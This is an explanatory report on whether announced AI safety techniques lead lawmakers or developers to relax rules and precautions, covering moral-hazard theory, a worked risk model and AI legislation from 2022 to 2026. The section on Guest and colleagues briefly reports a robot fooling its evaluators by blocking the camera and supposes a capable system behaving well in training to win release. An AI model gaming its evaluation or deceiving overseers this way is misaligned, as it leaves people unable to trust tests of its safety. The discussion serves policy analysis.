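# Do promised AI safety techniques weaken regulation more than they weaken precautions?

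## Political and personal moral hazard, and how to compare them

Moral hazard means taking less care against a risk because one is, or feels, protected from its consequences. The idea comes from insurance, and economists, lawyers and climate researchers have since applied it to bank rescues, flood defences, seat belts and proposals to cool the planet. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies and researchers regularly announce safety techniques, such as filters that block dangerous answers, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and training procedures that keep a system's aims in line with its makers' wishes. If people become less careful because of such an announcement, they lose part of the technique's benefit.

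When a technical solution seems to be on its way, legislators and regulators may weaken, postpone or drop rules for AI companies. Developers and users may likewise cut their own precautions, for instance by testing less before a release or no longer checking work they hand to a system. No published study appears to have measured both reactions to the same AI announcement. Comparing the damage they do requires evidence from fields with longer records, such as flood control, road safety and climate policy, as well as AI's own short record.

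### From fire insurance to technical fixes

Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, starts from the insurers' definition, which is that cover against a loss tends to weaken the incentive to prevent that loss or limit its cost. A shopkeeper with theft cover, for example, may leave the door unlocked when he steps into the back office. This need not involve dishonesty, though the word "moral" once suggested it. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, recount that some nineteenth-century writers used the term for arson to collect insurance money and others for carelessness or bad character. A critic complained in 1885 that it "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Economists later narrowed it to undetected changes in behaviour that the insurance itself causes or worsens. Paul Krugman's definition, quoted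 in *Moral Hazard* from the university glossary Ethics Unwrapped, does not require an insurer. It applies when one person decides how much risk to take and somebody else bears the loss if things go badly.

According to Lin, the prediction assumes that people respond rationally to incentives, that they control how much care they take, and that money makes up for the loss. Where one of these assumptions fails, the effect shrinks. For example, higher workers' compensation benefits are associated with longer claims and more reported accidents, but not necessarily with more actual injuries. Researchers attribute this to premiums that rise with an employer's accident record. One study of compulsory car insurance found 2 per cent more traffic deaths for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured motorists. Others found weaker effects, probably because a payout does not fully compensate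 a driver for a serious injury. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of the harm still falls on the person who takes less care.

Unlike an insurance policy, a safety device lowers the risk itself. When people change their own behaviour in response to a change in perceived risk, it is usually called risk compensation. For example, children in protective gear may play more roughly. A review that Lin cites found risk compensation after some safety measures and none after others. The factors that matter include how visible the measure is, how far it changes people's perception of the risk, what they want from the activity and how much control they have over the danger. Because people respond to perceived risk, a well-publicised technique that does little could change behaviour more than an effective one that nobody has heard of. If safety work has encouraged people to believe that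 a risk is lower than it is, they have a false sense of security.

Crowding out is a broader concept still. It occurs when one safety measure reduces anyone's support for another, and crowding in occurs when it increases that support. Wagner and Merk, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, illustrate both with a patient whose doctor prescribes statins. Someone who already exercises sensibly might exercise slightly less, while someone who never exercised might take the prescription as a warning and start. We can't tell from the definition which response will prevail. With AI too, an announcement could alarm people as easily as reassure them, because a company that announces a defence against a danger also draws attention to it.

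### Whether "moral hazard" is the right name

Wagner and Merk think "moral hazard" is the wrong term when applied to technical fixes. They discuss solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, which critics fear will weaken efforts to cut emissions. In economics, moral hazard usually involves two parties, one of whom insures the other. A society that turns to geoengineering to put off hard work looks more like a person with poor self-control, and they prefer the term "crowding out". They also object to the word "moral" because it makes any trade-off between two measures sound like a vice.

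Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, make the objection more precise. They argue that "risk compensation" is a better term than "moral hazard" when the same person adopts a safeguard and decides what risks to run, as with condoms. But they concede that when a government decides whether to provide, advertise or suppress a technology, its relationship to its citizens is somewhat like an insurer's to a policyholder. Lin tries to assign these roles for geoengineering. The insurer is the public body that sponsors or approves the scheme, and the insured are the voters, or the policymakers who might be tempted to cut back on emission controls. As Lin admits, the roles overlap, which weakens the conflict of interest that creates moral hazard in insurance.

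How well the idea of moral hazard applies to AI depends on who becomes less careful. Someone who stops double-checking a chatbot's medical advice because its maker has advertised a new safeguard bears most of the consequences, so this is risk compensation. The risk falls on strangers when a developer cuts its testing, and on constituents when a legislator drops a rule. Krugman's distinction between the one who decides and the one who bears the consequences applies to both, even though neither case involves insurance. The term therefore fits where the stakes for other people are highest. It still needs to be defined before use, because *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?* documents at least eight different meanings in the writing on geoengineering alone.

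Jebari and colleagues want to replace the moral hazard frame. An insurer, they point out, has one product to price and must take the customer's carelessness as given, whereas policymakers have many instruments and can act on the carelessness directly. The substitution that people fear most happens when governments choose policies, and nothing forces governments to choose only one. Talk of moral hazard makes matters worse, they argue, by suggesting that one measure can replace the other. Their alternative, "risk-response feedback", evaluates packages of policies. For each package, an analyst would trace the direct effects on the risk and the indirect effects on behaviour, in either direction. A sea wall might make people readier to pollute, or seeing it every day might remind them that the sea is rising. The analyst would then ask what else to do alongside the wall to keep the first response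 small.

This is sound advice for a well-meaning planner, but it helps less when the planner is the one who relaxes. Policymakers will add further measures to contain a bad reaction only if they want to contain it, and a legislature that has just shelved a bill because industry promised a fix does not. We also still need to measure the reactions under the new frame, since Jebari and colleagues say themselves that the verdict on the sea wall depends on the relative size of the two responses. Their warning against treating the reaction as a fixed property of a technique is useful, because the same announcement could have quite different effects in a country with strong rules already in force and in one with none.

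### The two reactions defined

Here, a promised technique is a technical safety measure that someone has announced but not yet shown to work at the scale claimed. A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company can withdraw at any time.

Political moral hazard occurs when legislators or regulators respond to the announcement of a safety technique by weakening, delaying or dropping binding rules more than the technique's demonstrated effect warrants. Personal moral hazard occurs when developers or users, whether firms or individuals, respond to the announcement by cutting their own precautions more than that effect warrants.

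The distinction between political and personal moral hazard appears to have no direct precedent, and the definitions are this report's own. The closest earlier distinction is in a University of California dissertation, *Three Essays on Moral Hazard and Federal Disaster Financing*, which separates moral hazard among recipients of disaster aid from moral hazard among the elected officials who help oversee it. According to the Mises Institute's *Free Market*, public-choice theorists, who study politics with the tools of economics, often portray parliaments as agents prone to moral hazard and voters as their poorly informed principals. Other sources use similar terms in different senses, which could mislead readers. Truthdig's *Political Moral Hazard* uses that phrase for unpunished wrongdoing in Washington and on Wall Street. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The Hidden Costs of Good Intentions*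 uses "public-sector moral hazard" for citizens taking bigger risks because they expect the government to bail them out, which this report would call personal moral hazard.

The political reaction differs from the personal one in three ways. First, a few hundred legislators, or one agency, set the rules for everybody, so a single decision can remove protection across a whole industry. Firms and users drop their private precautions one by one, and some keep them.

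Political and personal moral hazard also differ in who bears the harm. Officials who relax a rule bear little of the resulting risk beyond the risk to their careers, while individual users often bear a lot of it. Developers fall in between, since they lose customers and perhaps pay damages after an accident, but much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with them. Firms may therefore behave more like politicians than like users. One of two letters published in 2021 under the title *Solar Climate Intervention* in *Issues in Science and Technology* says that politicians and businesses have stronger incentives than individuals to seize on an excuse for delay in climate policy. The letter offers no measurements, but it is a reason to consider firms and users separately when looking at evidence on personal moral hazard.

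The last difference is that weakened precautions tend to be easier to restore than weakened regulation. A company can restore a cancelled test within weeks, while a legislature that has let a bill die may need another session, a new majority or a disaster before it passes one. There are exceptions. A regulator can sometimes issue an emergency order overnight, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot take them back.

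Neither reaction requires anyone to be fooled. Wagner and Merk expect fossil-fuel interests to use geoengineering as one more excuse to lobby against emission cuts, whatever they believe about it. An AI company could likewise cite a promised technique to legislators while privately doubting it, and legislators who never wanted a rule could welcome the argument.

### When relaxing is right

If a technique works, some loosening of rules and precautions makes sense. Rules cost money and take time, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) warns that too many of them could stifle innovation and discourage investment in new systems. It is also normal for one safety measure to reduce the need for another. According to the other letter in Issues in Science and Technology, a household with solar panels similarly gains less from insulation.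 Warranted relaxation is the loosening of rules or precautions that a technique's demonstrated effect would justify, so a fall in regulation after a safety advance is not proof of failure. The hazard is that rules or precautions are relaxed because a technique is promised, before it has been shown to work.

That leaves room for dispute about how much is warranted. According to the same letter, the answer depends mainly on whether the original level of care was about right, which the argument for trading one measure against another assumes. The letter questions that assumption for climate policy, where emission cuts have fallen far short, and anyone who thinks AI is under-regulated will question it for AI. On that view, a new technique should first make up the shortfall, and only safety gains beyond that could justify looser rules. The answer also depends on whose interests count, because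 a technique can make a product safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for everyone else, a gap known as the dangerous valley.

Results also take time, and they can disappoint. Experiments with ocean iron fertilisation, a scheme to make plankton absorb more carbon, lowered enthusiasm for it, according to *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* in Issues in Science and Technology. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring too much proof before regulating can make it harder to gather the information that good regulation needs. A legislature that demands proof of danger before it acts, but accepts a press release as grounds for holding off, requires much stronger evidence for regulating than for waiting.

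### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows how to put the two reactions on one scale. Suppose that three layers of protection each stop a fraction of the harm that reaches them: the technique stops *t*, private precautions stop *p* and binding rules stop *g*. With no protection at all, risk stands at 100. Then

Risk = 100 × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*).

Before the technique arrives, *p* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.3, which gives a risk of 42. Its developers promise *t* = 0.5 but deliver 0.2. If nobody reacts, risk falls by 8.4 points to 33.6. The offset share is the proportion of that reduction lost when people react. If private precautions (*p*) fall to 0.3, for instance, risk is 39.2, so 5.6 of the 8.4 points are lost, an offset share of 67 per cent. If the offset share is above 100 per cent, people are less safe than if the technique had never appeared.

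| Situation | *t* | *p* | *g* | Risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 42 | – |
| Technique delivers 0.2, nobody reacts | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 33.6 | 0% |
| Private precautions slip | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 39.2 | 67% |
| Rules slip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 43.2 | 114% |
| Both slip | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50.4 | 200% |
| Technique delivers the promised 0.5, both slip | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 31.5 | 50% |

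The political reaction looks worse here only because the example assumes that the rules slip by 0.2 and private precautions by 0.1. If the rules had also slipped by 0.1, risk would be 38.4 and the political offset share would be 57 per cent, less than the personal one. The example shows how to compare the two reactions, but not which is larger.

For any fall in private precautions from *p* to *p*′, the offset share is (1 − *t*)(*p* − *p*′) / *t*(1 − *p*), and the formula for rules is the same with *g* in place of *p*. Because *t* is in the denominator, the benefit of a weak technique is easily cancelled. The same small slip in private precautions cancels 67 per cent of the benefit at *t* = 0.2 but 17 per cent at *t* = 0.5. Acting on a promise is dangerous because slips that would be tolerable with the promised effect can cancel much of the benefit of a weaker technique. With the promised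 effect, both slips together would still have left the result at 31.5, well below the original 42.

The offset share measures how large a reaction is, but whether the reaction was excessive is a separate judgement. One crude standard is that risk must not end up above 42. If private precautions stay unchanged, a technique that delivers 0.2 then justifies letting the rules fall to 0.125, so the assumed fall to 0.1 goes only slightly too far. By the same standard, a technique that delivered 0.5 would justify abolishing the rules, since risk would be 30 without them. Anyone who thought 42 was too high to begin with would accept a smaller cut to the rules in both cases.

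### How rules hold private precautions up

*p* and *g* are probably not independent, although the table treats them that way. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), most developers might prefer to be careful, but if competition pushes one of them to cut corners, the others come under pressure to follow. Rules can prevent this by holding everyone to the same standard, and *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an online forum essay, adds that enforcement lets cautious laboratories stay competitive. The 2021 work on over-regulation models this kind of competition, with each team repeatedly choosing whether to follow safety precautions. Under some conditions, the group is better off if every team follows them, but each team does better by ignoring them. Voluntary precautions are then unlikely to last long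 without enforcement.

This changes how to assign blame. Suppose, in the example, that developers take 0.1 of their 0.4 in precautions only because the rules require it. When the rules fall to 0.1, private precautions fall too, to 0.3, and risk rises to 50.4 although no developer felt any safer. An observer who counted the two declines separately would record a large personal reaction, even though the whole 200 per cent increase in risk was political in origin.

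More rules do not always lead to more private care, however. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a company builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialists then adapt it for particular uses. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can backfire. Suitable standards on both the company and the specialists act as a commitment device and make both safety and performance higher than they would be without regulation. These results come from a model rather than data on actual firms, but they suggest that the damage from relaxing a rule depends on which rule it is and whom it binds.

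### What to ask of each case

Analysts rarely have values for *t*, *p* and *g* in real cases, but they can still answer the same five questions. The first is what was promised, including who made the claim, what they said the technique would do, how large an effect they claimed, and by when. A vague promise makes the later comparison harder, and may be politically convenient for that reason.

The second question is what the technique delivered, and who measured it. This is hard to answer for AI, since *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists selective disclosure among the biases in the evidence that AI researchers produce. The third question is what officials did. This is usually the easiest to establish because bills, deadlines and budgets leave dated records, though a rule that nobody proposed because a fix seemed near leaves none. The fourth question is what firms and individuals did.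 Answering it requires evidence of their conduct, such as tests run or speeds driven, and survey answers about what people would do are a poor substitute.

Finally, the change could have another cause, since governments cut rules for many reasons. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes policymakers who since 2022 have given up AI oversight because they fear that a rival power will dominate the technology. If a government drops a safety rule for that reason a month after a laboratory unveils a new safeguard, the timing will fit political moral hazard even though the safeguard didn't cause the change.

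## AI safety promises and AI legislation, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento have debated rules for AI while companies announced a series of safety measures. If promised techniques lead officials to relax, we would expect companies to have offered their techniques as a reason for leniency, and officials to have repeated the argument when they dropped or softened a rule. There are examples of companies doing this but hardly any of officials doing it. The rules that failed or shrank usually did so for more ordinary reasons, such as cost, lobbying and rivalry with China.

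### How safety work could mislead rule-makers

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, explain how work on alignment could give people a false sense of security. By alignment they mean the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. They wrote for governments and foundations that might fund this work, which they expect to do a lot of good. They worry about a false sense of security among "deployment decision-makers", who include regulators as well as company executives.

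One danger is that a system looks safer than it is. Researchers trained a robot to grasp objects, and it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. A more capable system might behave well in training so that its developer would release it, though this was still hypothetical in 2023. Safeguards against misuse can also mislead people. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after trolls got it to post abusive messages.

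A technique can also work on today's systems but fail on later ones. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved badly in public. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have made it better behaved with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. But they suggest that the world may have been lucky that Microsoft didn't. The episode caused little harm and drew attention to the alignment problem. A polite Bing might have persuaded people that the problem was under control, even though the same method might not work on more powerful systems.

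Finally, a company can do safety work that only looks helpful. Such work may be cheaper than work that reduces risk, and it can protect the company's reputation or help it avoid regulation and boycotts. In a footnote, Guest and colleagues add that a technique may address only part of a risk. A model trained to refuse questions about using viruses as weapons might still answer questions about other pathogens, and officials who heard about the training might not realise this.

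Safety techniques that work on current AI systems but fail to scale are the biggest worry for binding rules, because a legislature that mistakes their temporary success for lasting safety may pass no law at all, even if nobody has tried to deceive it. A regulator who misjudges a single system, by comparison, approves one bad release and can perhaps reverse it. The legislature's mistake is also the hardest to detect, since the techniques do work for now.

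Guest and colleagues do not identify a government that weakened a rule for any of these reasons, and their Bing example depends on a guess about how people would have reacted to a better chatbot. They also point out that a technique can legitimately lighten the burden of regulation. For instance, if the law requires AI decisions to be explainable, better methods for inspecting a model's internal workings help a company comply at lower cost, while the rule stays as strict as before.

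Guest and colleagues propose remedies that include outside audits, a norm that researchers announcing a technique also say whether it is likely to work on more capable systems, and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release. The audits could be voluntary, or, they suggest, governments could mandate them. But legislators who already feel safe have less reason to require the audits that would correct their mistake.

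### Safety scores that rise with capability

It is easier to do safety work for show when outsiders can't tell a safety improvement from an ordinary product improvement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can separate the two. They define safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

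The researchers collected language models' scores on tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. Among the 26 chat models, that score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

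Models' rankings on two common tests of alignment with human preferences closely matched their rankings on capability. The correlation with capability was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 questions, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The two alignment tests correlated almost equally well with the amount of computation used in training, at 79.8 and 61.5 per cent. A company could therefore expect to improve its alignment scores by training a larger model, without any additional safety work.

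The higher score could be true, since more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, as Ren and colleagues say. But they can also do more harm if someone misuses them deliberately, and a test of whether people like the answers won't measure that. In the invented example with three layers of protection, an official who took the score as evidence of a new safeguard would overestimate *t*, the share of harm that the technique stops.

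The study is about measurement and contains no evidence on how officials react. Its models, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are now old, so its percentages describe the field in 2024. Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. The American state laws that followed mostly avoid the problem because they don't rely on benchmark scores. They require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which a company can't do by training a larger model.

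### Whether the bottleneck is technical or political

A different complaint about technical work circulated on AI safety forums in 2025 and 2026. Its supporters argue that researchers already know of many cheap measures that would reduce the risk from present and near-future systems, such as incident reporting, outside testing and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They say competition has kept companies from adopting enough of these measures, so somebody has to enforce them, and that requires officials who understand the danger. In their view, another technique would only add to the measures that few are putting into practice. They often accept that nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than humans, but reply that political will would give researchers time to find out, and that adopting the known measures would show whether they are enough.

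This argument is about where to spend effort and does not depend on moral hazard. Research could draw talent and money away from advocacy even if no official ever heard of the results. Both arguments apply when a government funds research instead of passing a rule, or praises safety in a summit declaration and then does nothing. Some people who call for more advocacy also run organisations that lobby governments, so they have a stake in the conclusion, just as researchers have a stake in the opposite one.

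Others expect substantial regulation to arrive by default. This view gained support after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, when AI had done little visible harm. They argue that governments usually regulate new technologies that frighten people, and that AI will improve in public over years, so officials will see failures, consult experts and tighten the rules. They also argue that superficial tests will not reassure officials for long. They worry more about badly designed laws than about a lack of laws. If they are right, a promised technique might delay a rule but would be unlikely to prevent it.

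Events since then have not clearly favoured either side. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which is evidence against steady progress towards regulation. But California passed a law on advanced AI later that year, and the Illinois legislature passed a stricter bill in 2026. Individual cases give better evidence of whether promised techniques contributed to the setbacks.

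### Episodes from Brussels, Washington and Sacramento

| Episode | What was promised | Did an official cite it as a reason for restraint? | What happened to binding rules | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission to the EU, 2022 | Limits on use, detection of AI-made images | None known | One strict amendment failed, but other duties followed | Lobbying by several companies |
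| White House commitments and Superalignment, 2023 | Watermarks and pre-release tests; control of superintelligence within four years | None known | A new duty followed, then a new president revoked it | Change of government, competition with China |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | No particular technique | Only in general terms | Governor vetoed the bill | Cost to innovation, industry opposition |
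| California's SB 813, 2025–2026 | Private certification of AI safety | Yes, the bill's author | Proposed liability shield did not become law | Opposition from consumer groups |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors | Indirectly | No existing rule weakened | Hostility to regulation |

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to trade safety measures for lighter rules. In June 2023, TIME reported on European Commission documents that included a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, while they were working on the AI Act. OpenAI objected to a proposed amendment that would have classed systems such as its language model GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. It described its existing precautions, including limits on what users could generate and tools to detect AI-made images, and suggested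 that they were enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class.

Neither the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 nor the final Act of 2024 treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, so OpenAI got much of what it wanted on this point. But the documents don't show whether its request persuaded officials, and Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes. The final Act also has a whole chapter regulating the makers of general-purpose models, whereas the Commission's first draft, from 2021, contained no special duties for them. OpenAI's submission is therefore good evidence that a company will use safety work to argue against a rule, but weak evidence that the argument succeeds.

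In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, protect their models from theft and develop ways to label AI-made content, such as watermarks. The Biden administration presented the commitments as a first step, and the companies said they would last until regulations covering much the same ground took effect. Three months later, Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Officials therefore did not treat the promises as a substitute for rules, which would have been a clear case of political moral hazard. The revocation of that order had more to do with a new president's opposition to regulation and the fear of losing to China, which Abiri describes, than with confidence in safety techniques such as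 watermarking.

The same month, OpenAI made a more ambitious promise: to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling systems much smarter than people. It formed a team for this, called Superalignment, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune then reported that the team had never received the promised share of computing power.

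OpenAI's pledge fits the idea of a promised technique better than almost anything else in AI, and its collapse illustrates why it is dangerous to relax before a promised technique arrives. But there is no well-known case of a legislator citing the pledge as a reason to wait, though it may have reassured officials who didn't say so publicly. OpenAI also said in its announcement that managing the risk would require new institutions of governance as well as technical work.

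California came closer to passing a strict law. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms and created a state body to oversee them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of a later bill, quotes part of his veto message. Newsom questioned whether a model's cost and computing power were the right test of its danger, and wrote that "strategies and solutions" for catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving".

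That remark is the closest he came to citing a technique. He argued that the science was changing too quickly for the proposed rule, but he named no particular safeguard and did not claim that any had made the law unnecessary. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he also objected that the bill set strict standards based on size, regardless of whether companies used a system in high-risk settings.

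Newsom used the phrase "false sense of security" in his message to describe the effect of the bill itself. He feared that a law aimed only at the largest models would reassure the public while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. This was a legitimate objection to SB 1047, since a law can make people feel too safe just as a technique can, though a legislature could have answered it by widening the bill. Industry opposition is another possible explanation for the veto. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all argued against SB 1047, as had Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives. Newsom was also concerned about the effect on innovation in California, home to many of the leading AI companies. He could have vetoed the bill for any of these reasons without feeling safer because of a technical advance.

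### Legal protection for certified developers

SB 813 came closest to putting political moral hazard into law. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025, and Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, sponsored it. Under the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

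The bill relied on evaluation as its safety technique, assuming that private experts could inspect an AI system and determine whether its developer had taken enough care. In return, California would have given up much of its ordinary legal duty to take reasonable care and pay for the harm that carelessness causes. Nobody had shown that the experts' certificates would reduce harm as much as that duty does. McNerney's stated aim was to set strong standards without burdening developers with "endless red tape".

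Analysts for the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that once a developer had its certificate, it would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the minimum. A company that used a certified system would have a reason not to investigate it, because evidence that the company had known about a danger might help prove intentional misconduct. In their example, a company notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but sends the cars out anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot sue either the company or the developer. Certifiers would also be tempted to lower their standards to compete for customers. The change in the law would thus have weakened both the rule and the private precautions that depended on it.

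Under SB 813, the attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not alter the certifier's plan. Certifiers would check their own independence from the industry. Fathom thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. The analysts thought that SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for safety, whereas SB 813 would in effect set a maximum, because developers would do just enough to keep their certificates.

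SB 813 was more than an industry attempt to escape liability. A group of academics and civil society experts supported it, arguing that government agencies struggle to regulate a technology that changes so fast and that independent specialists could update their standards more quickly. This is a reasonable case for using private experts, but it doesn't explain why an injured person should lose the right to sue. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already consider good independent standards when deciding whether a company had been careful. Business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce thought its terms too vague, and TechNet, a technology industry association, wanted the state to build on existing international standards.

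In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence otherwise. In October Fathom was looking for lawmakers in other states to introduce similar bills with some immunity for companies that met safety standards, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By January 2026 the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), although an old fiscal note still mentioned it. TechNet still opposed the bill and now complained that it lacked clear incentives.

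Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the defence nor the presumption. A state agency will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but no company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

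How much protection remains is uncertain. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but describes the wording as unclear. The provision adds little if courts could weigh such evidence anyway, as the Consumer Attorneys claimed. Such evidence could even hurt a company that never repaired a fault its auditor found. Either way, companies still have a duty of care and an incentive to keep looking for dangers.

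SB 813 therefore provides evidence both for and against political moral hazard. A legislator proposed relaxing a binding rule in exchange for an unproven safety method, which is the first half of political moral hazard. Legislative staff then identified the danger, consumer groups campaigned against it, and the immunity was removed. California had specialist staff and organised opponents, and the proposal was easy to see because it was a clause in a bill. A decision not to draft a rule would have received much less scrutiny.

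### Rules delayed because a technique was not ready

In California, doubts about a safety method held back binding rules more visibly than confidence in one did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis from July, lists bills that at some stage required companies to undergo independent audits. An early version of SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced AI, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. Early versions of bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care contained similar requirements. By July 2026, California had enacted none of these audit requirements. The privacy organisation EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* also notes that several testing and safety requirements were removed from SB 53.

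In a letter opposing AB 1405, a companion bill to SB 813 that regulates auditors, industry associations called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". They said it had no agreed procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex work. The Assembly analysts concluded from such remarks that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits among legislators.

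The associations had a point, since an audit by someone without standards or independence could itself create a false sense of security. But trade groups also opposed the bills that would create those standards. The Business Software Alliance argued that a California system would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. Each objection is defensible on its own, but together they would have made California wait for an auditing profession to develop without helping to create it.

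This problem differs from political moral hazard, and fixing one could worsen the other. If promised techniques make officials complacent, the officials should demand better proof before relaxing, but that demand will prolong the delay if immature techniques are their reason to wait. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 partly fits the pattern of delay, since it emphasized that solutions were still changing.

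California has since begun to establish a profession of AI auditors. AB 1405 will require auditors to register if they audit the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, but it does not require developers to commission these audits. So far, the voluntary scheme has not stopped Governor Newsom from seeking more regulation. Nine days after signing the two laws, he issued an order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, he also asked for expert advice by mid-November on stronger measures, including placing auditors inside AI companies and requiring a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

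At the federal level, the danger is that voluntary audits will delay legislation rather than weaken it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police". There was no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI for it to weaken, and it is too recent to show whether Congress will treat it as a reason to postpone one. Trump had opposed new regulation long before the companies promised anything, so if Congress does nothing, his opposition will be at least as good an explanation.

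### Watermarks and audits as legal duties

Legislators can also turn a promised safety technique into a legal requirement. Watermarking was one of the voluntary commitments of July 2023. In September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act. It requires large providers of generative AI to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, with a fine for each violation. Legislators later postponed the start by seven months, to 2 August 2026 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

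Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. The version adopted in 2024 set the same starting date for this requirement as California's law. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

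We can't say that the companies' promise caused these laws, because European officials had proposed transparency duties for AI-made images and video in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. But once the leading developers had said they could label their output, they could hardly argue that a legal duty to do so was impossible to meet. Labelling is also cheap compared with outside audits or a delayed release, which made the rule easy to accept.

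A legal duty to watermark does not mean that watermarking works. People can strip the information attached to an image, or take a screenshot that leaves it behind. If voters and officials come to believe that anything without a label is genuine, the law could produce the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues feared. But the law has not replaced a stronger rule. Watermarking deals with deception, and a government can require it without giving up any means of dealing with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

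Illinois legislators similarly wrote audits into SB 315, which they passed in May 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill resembles California's SB 53 in requiring the largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It goes further by requiring them to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, and must describe any important failure to comply and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary of the auditor's report, and state officials can see the full version. By July the governor had signalled that he intended to sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it.

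Illinois legislators faced the same shortage of standards and experienced auditors as California's, but they required audits anyway. The state of auditing therefore can't be the whole reason California had not required them. Legislators, interest groups and governors in the two states reached different conclusions from much the same evidence, which supports the forum writers who see politics as the main constraint. Illinois also acted without first having a disaster in the state, which gives some support to those who expected regulation by default.

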